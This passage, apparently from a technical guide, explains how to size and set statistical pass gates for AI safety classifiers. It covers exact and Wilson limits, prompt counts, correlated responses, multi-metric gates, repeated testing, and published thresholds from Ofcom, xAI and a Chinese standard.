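The false-pass rate is lower when responses to the same prompt are less alike. If all 60 responses were independent, the Wilson rule would pass a classifier with a recall of 0.80 3% of the time. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, a beta-binomial calculation gives about 15%.

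The bootstrap's rate of 7% comes entirely from sets without a miss, for which its interval is the single point 1. The exact limit stays below 1 even for these sets. If the classifier catches all 12 prompts, the one-sided exact limit is the recall that would give it a 5% chance of doing so, which is $0.05^{1/12} = 0.779$.

A set of 12 prompts can't pass this gate on an exact test, even if the classifier catches all 12. With no misses, the lower limit is 0.794 for 13 prompts and 0.807 for 14, so a set needs at least 14 prompts to pass. A set of 12 can still show that a classifier is bad, because the upper limit is below 0.80 if it catches six or fewer. Catching 7 to 12 is inconclusive, and the team could have worked this out before labelling anything.

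### How many prompts to collect

If the classifier makes no errors, the number of independent prompts needed to support a recall of at least $r$ is

$$n \geq \frac{\log \alpha}{\log r}$$

where $\alpha$ is the allowed false-pass rate. *RubricWorld* uses the same formula, written in terms of the highest acceptable error rate, $1 - r$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a team needs 59 prompts to support a recall of 0.95 and 299 to support 0.99. Kaur also arrives at 299 as the number of harmless results needed to rule out a harm rate of 1%, since the calculation is the same.

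A team that expects some misses can look up how many it can afford.

| Recall to support | Prompts needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These are counts of harmful prompts, and a prompt counts as caught only if the classifier flags all of its harmful responses. If 8.5% of prompts draw a harmful response, as in the Mishra corpus, a team would need roughly 700 prompts to get 59 harmful ones and 3,500 to get 299.

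The smallest set on which a classifier can pass is usually too small to plan for, because a good classifier will often fail. A classifier with a true recall of 0.95 has only a 49% chance of catching 14 out of 14 prompts. If the team collects 30 prompts and allows two misses, its chance of passing rises to 81%, while a classifier with a recall of 0.80 still passes less than 5% of the time. The team should choose one row and one number of misses in advance.

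### New prompts or more responses to each prompt

For a fixed number of labels, new prompts are almost always better than more responses to the same prompts. Anglin considers a team that can label 400 texts to estimate a metric of 0.90, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The 95% Agresti-Coull interval has a half-width of 0.043 with groups of 10 and 0.093 with groups of 50. Part of this difference comes from the correction for few groups, because 400 texts in groups of 50 make only eight.

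In Miller's illustration of repeated answers, the variance of the average with $K$ answers per question, relative to one answer, is

$$\frac{1 + 2/K}{3}$$

Suppose a team has 12 harmful prompts with one response each and can label 48 more responses. Labeling four more responses per prompt would reduce the variance by 53%, since the formula gives 0.47 for $K = 5$. Labeling one response to each of 48 new prompts would reduce it by 80%.

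The formula assumes that questions are independent, that scores are 0 or 1, and that the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. These assumptions imply an average score of 0.5, so they don't fit a classifier with high recall. The exact saving will differ for such a classifier, but new prompts still help more than more responses to existing prompts whenever responses to the same prompt tend to agree.

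Extra responses per prompt can still reduce the number of prompts a team needs. The table shows how many prompts, each with five harmful responses, would support a recall of 0.95 under the beta-binomial model if the classifier misses none of the responses.

| Intraclass correlation | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 26 |
| 1 | 59 |

To use the smaller numbers, the team needs an estimate of the correlation from an earlier, similar test. Otherwise 59 is the safe choice.

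It can also make sense to collect more than one response per prompt because a new prompt may take an expert an hour, while another response takes seconds to generate. If a new prompt takes $c$ times as much effort as another labelled response, the variance for a given total effort is smallest with about $\sqrt{c(1-\rho)/\rho}$ responses per prompt. When $c = 10$, that is about three responses if the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5 and nine or ten if it is 0.1.

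Some studies of language-model safety recommend more samples per prompt, which suits a team that wants to know how a model behaves on each particular prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single response matched the majority label only 92.5% of the time. It recommends at least three samples per prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of failure probability kept improving noticeably up to about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. For an average over all prompts, errors on individual prompts partly cancel, and having many prompts matters more than sampling each one many times.

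### Gates on several metrics or categories

A classifier that flags everything passes any gate that tests only recall. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) describes the reverse problem in software that sorts security alerts. A system can keep its error rate low by automating almost nothing, so the paper adds a second gate that sets a minimum share of alerts the system must act on. In *READY or Not*, Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only by sending every case to a human reviewer.

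Safety classifiers therefore need to meet thresholds for both recall and precision, or for both recall and the false positive rate. Suppose both thresholds in the worked example are 0.80, with precision measured at the held-out set's 30% harm rate. The ungrouped Wilson lower limits are both 0.839, so the classifier passes. With a correction for grouping, the one-sided lower limits are 0.815 for precision and 0.67 for recall. Precision still passes, but there is too little evidence that recall is at least 0.80.

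If a classifier must pass both gates, the team can use a 5% error rate for each without further correction. A classifier that is bad on either metric passes only if the limit for that metric is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, a good classifier is less likely to pass two gates than one. If it has an 80% chance of passing each gate and the results are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing both.

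A team needs to correct for multiple claims when one success among several is enough, or when it wants 95% confidence that all its published limits hold at once. The simplest method divides the error rate by the number of claims. In *RubricWorld*'s example, four claims get 1.25% each. Each check then needs 53 cases instead of 36 to rule out a degradation rate above 8% with no observed degradations. *SafeStart* uses the Holm correction for its three affected models, which tests the smallest p-value against a third of the error rate, the next against half of it, and the last against all of it.

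Requiring a classifier to pass in every harm category takes many prompts. To show a recall of at least 0.80 in each of the 14 BeaverTails categories, a team needs at least 14 harmful prompts per category, or 196 in total. With that minimum, the classifier must catch all 196, and one with a true recall of 0.95 in every category has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of doing so. With 70 harmful prompts per category, or 980 in total, and up to eight misses allowed in each, its chance of passing all 14 is about 89%.

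A team that can't collect that many could gate overall recall and, separately, recall in the two or three categories where a miss would do the most damage. It can report the other categories with their intervals. Anglin likewise advises planning the sample size around subgroups if their results matter.

### Repeated attempts on the same held-out set

Suppose the team retrains the classifier on the prompt it missed and runs the same test again. Recall is now 60/60 and the one-sided Wilson limit is 0.957, but the classifier may be no better on new prompts, because the test now includes a prompt it was trained on.

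Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a false pass, even with fresh prompts. If five versions each have a true recall of 0.80 and each takes an exact test on 14 new prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 20%. Dividing the 5% error rate across the five attempts would allow 1% for each, and each version would then have to catch 21 prompts without a miss.

The same division works on a single held-out set if the team has fixed its five candidates beforehand. It also works if an outside evaluator keeps the set secret and reveals only whether each version passed. The developers then build each new version knowing only that the earlier ones didn't pass, so they can't adapt it to particular prompts. Once they see which examples the classifier missed, they need new prompts.

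Adding prompts after an inconclusive result can raise the false-pass rate too. A team might plan to pass a classifier if it has no misses on 14 prompts, and otherwise continue to 22 prompts and allow one miss, then to 30 and allow two. Each step alone has a false-pass rate below 5%, but a classifier with a true recall of 0.80 passes at one of the three steps 8.6% of the time. The team should fix the number of steps in advance and divide the allowed false-pass rate among them.

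Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, target rates, sampling method and decision criteria before deciding whether to deploy, and that independent bodies keep the held-out prompts. The reporting template can then refer to the registered criteria.

### The objection that strict gates block good classifiers

A lower-limit gate blocks many classifiers whose true performance is above the threshold. With 14 prompts and a threshold of 0.80, it blocks a classifier with a true recall of 0.95 about half the time. Blocking such a classifier can make users less safe if the alternative is an older, weaker classifier or none.

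The false blocks come mostly from having too few prompts, and a team can reduce them by collecting more. A point-estimate gate instead passes bad classifiers. With 12 prompts, it passes one with a true recall of 0.70 about 25% of the time. If the team thinks the lower-limit gate is too strict, it can lower the threshold or accept a higher false-pass rate, and state that choice openly.

Kaur shows how to base the choice on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose deploying a bad system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the team initially thinks the system is equally likely to be good or bad. The team should then deploy only if the results multiply the odds that the system is good by at least 100.

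In the worked example, suppose a good classifier has a recall of 0.95 and a bad one 0.80. Catching 11 of 12 prompts is only 1.7 times as likely with the good classifier as with the bad one. If we wrongly treated the 60 responses as independent, this ratio would appear to be about 12. To reach a ratio of 100, a classifier would have to catch 27 harmful prompts without a miss.

The objection is strongest when the new classifier would replace an existing one. An absolute threshold may then be the wrong test, and it would be better to test whether the new classifier is worse than the old one by more than a small margin, as *SafeStart* does for its models. This does not necessarily take fewer prompts. Kaur calculates that detecting that a 1% harm rate has halved, with 80% power, takes about 3,679 prompts for each model, far more than the 299 needed to rule out a rate of 1%. Testing both classifiers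 on the same prompts would usually reduce the number.

### Numeric gates in published documents

No developer or regulator appears to have published a numeric pass mark for a safety classifier's precision or recall in 2025 or 2026. The closest examples either score the evidence about a classifier or set a target for a whole AI system.

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can require online services to use accredited technology to detect terrorism and child sexual abuse content. Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) sets pass marks, including 80 out of 100 for performance metrics and 60 overall. But assessors award points for how robust and complete the developer's evidence is, and the draft sets no minimum precision or recall. In an earlier proposal, Ofcom listed accuracy and F1 among the metrics for which it might calculate thresholds through independent testing. Ofcom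 rejected mandatory independent testing in May 2026, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) that September.

xAI (2025) published a risk management framework with quantitative thresholds. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch quotes a target answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" and objects that xAI doesn't specify whether this includes jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The target applies to the model together with its safeguards, not to a classifier alone. To support the target with an exact test, a team would need to run 59 independent queries and get no answers. xAI (2026) has since published another framework, so the target may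 have changed.

A Chinese national standard for generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. According to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, it requires a service to refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it should refuse and at most 5% of 300 legitimate ones. This resembles requiring a classifier to meet thresholds for both recall and false positive rate, although the standard measures refusals by the whole service.

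The rule, as the consultancy describes it, uses the point estimate. A service that would refuse 95% of such questions in the long run passes the first requirement about 57% of the time, and one that would refuse 93% passes about 10% of the time. A lower-limit rule with a 5% false-pass rate would require 292 refusals out of 300 instead of 285. These figures assume that the 300 questions are independent, so a question bank with many variations on a few templates would need a higher pass mark.
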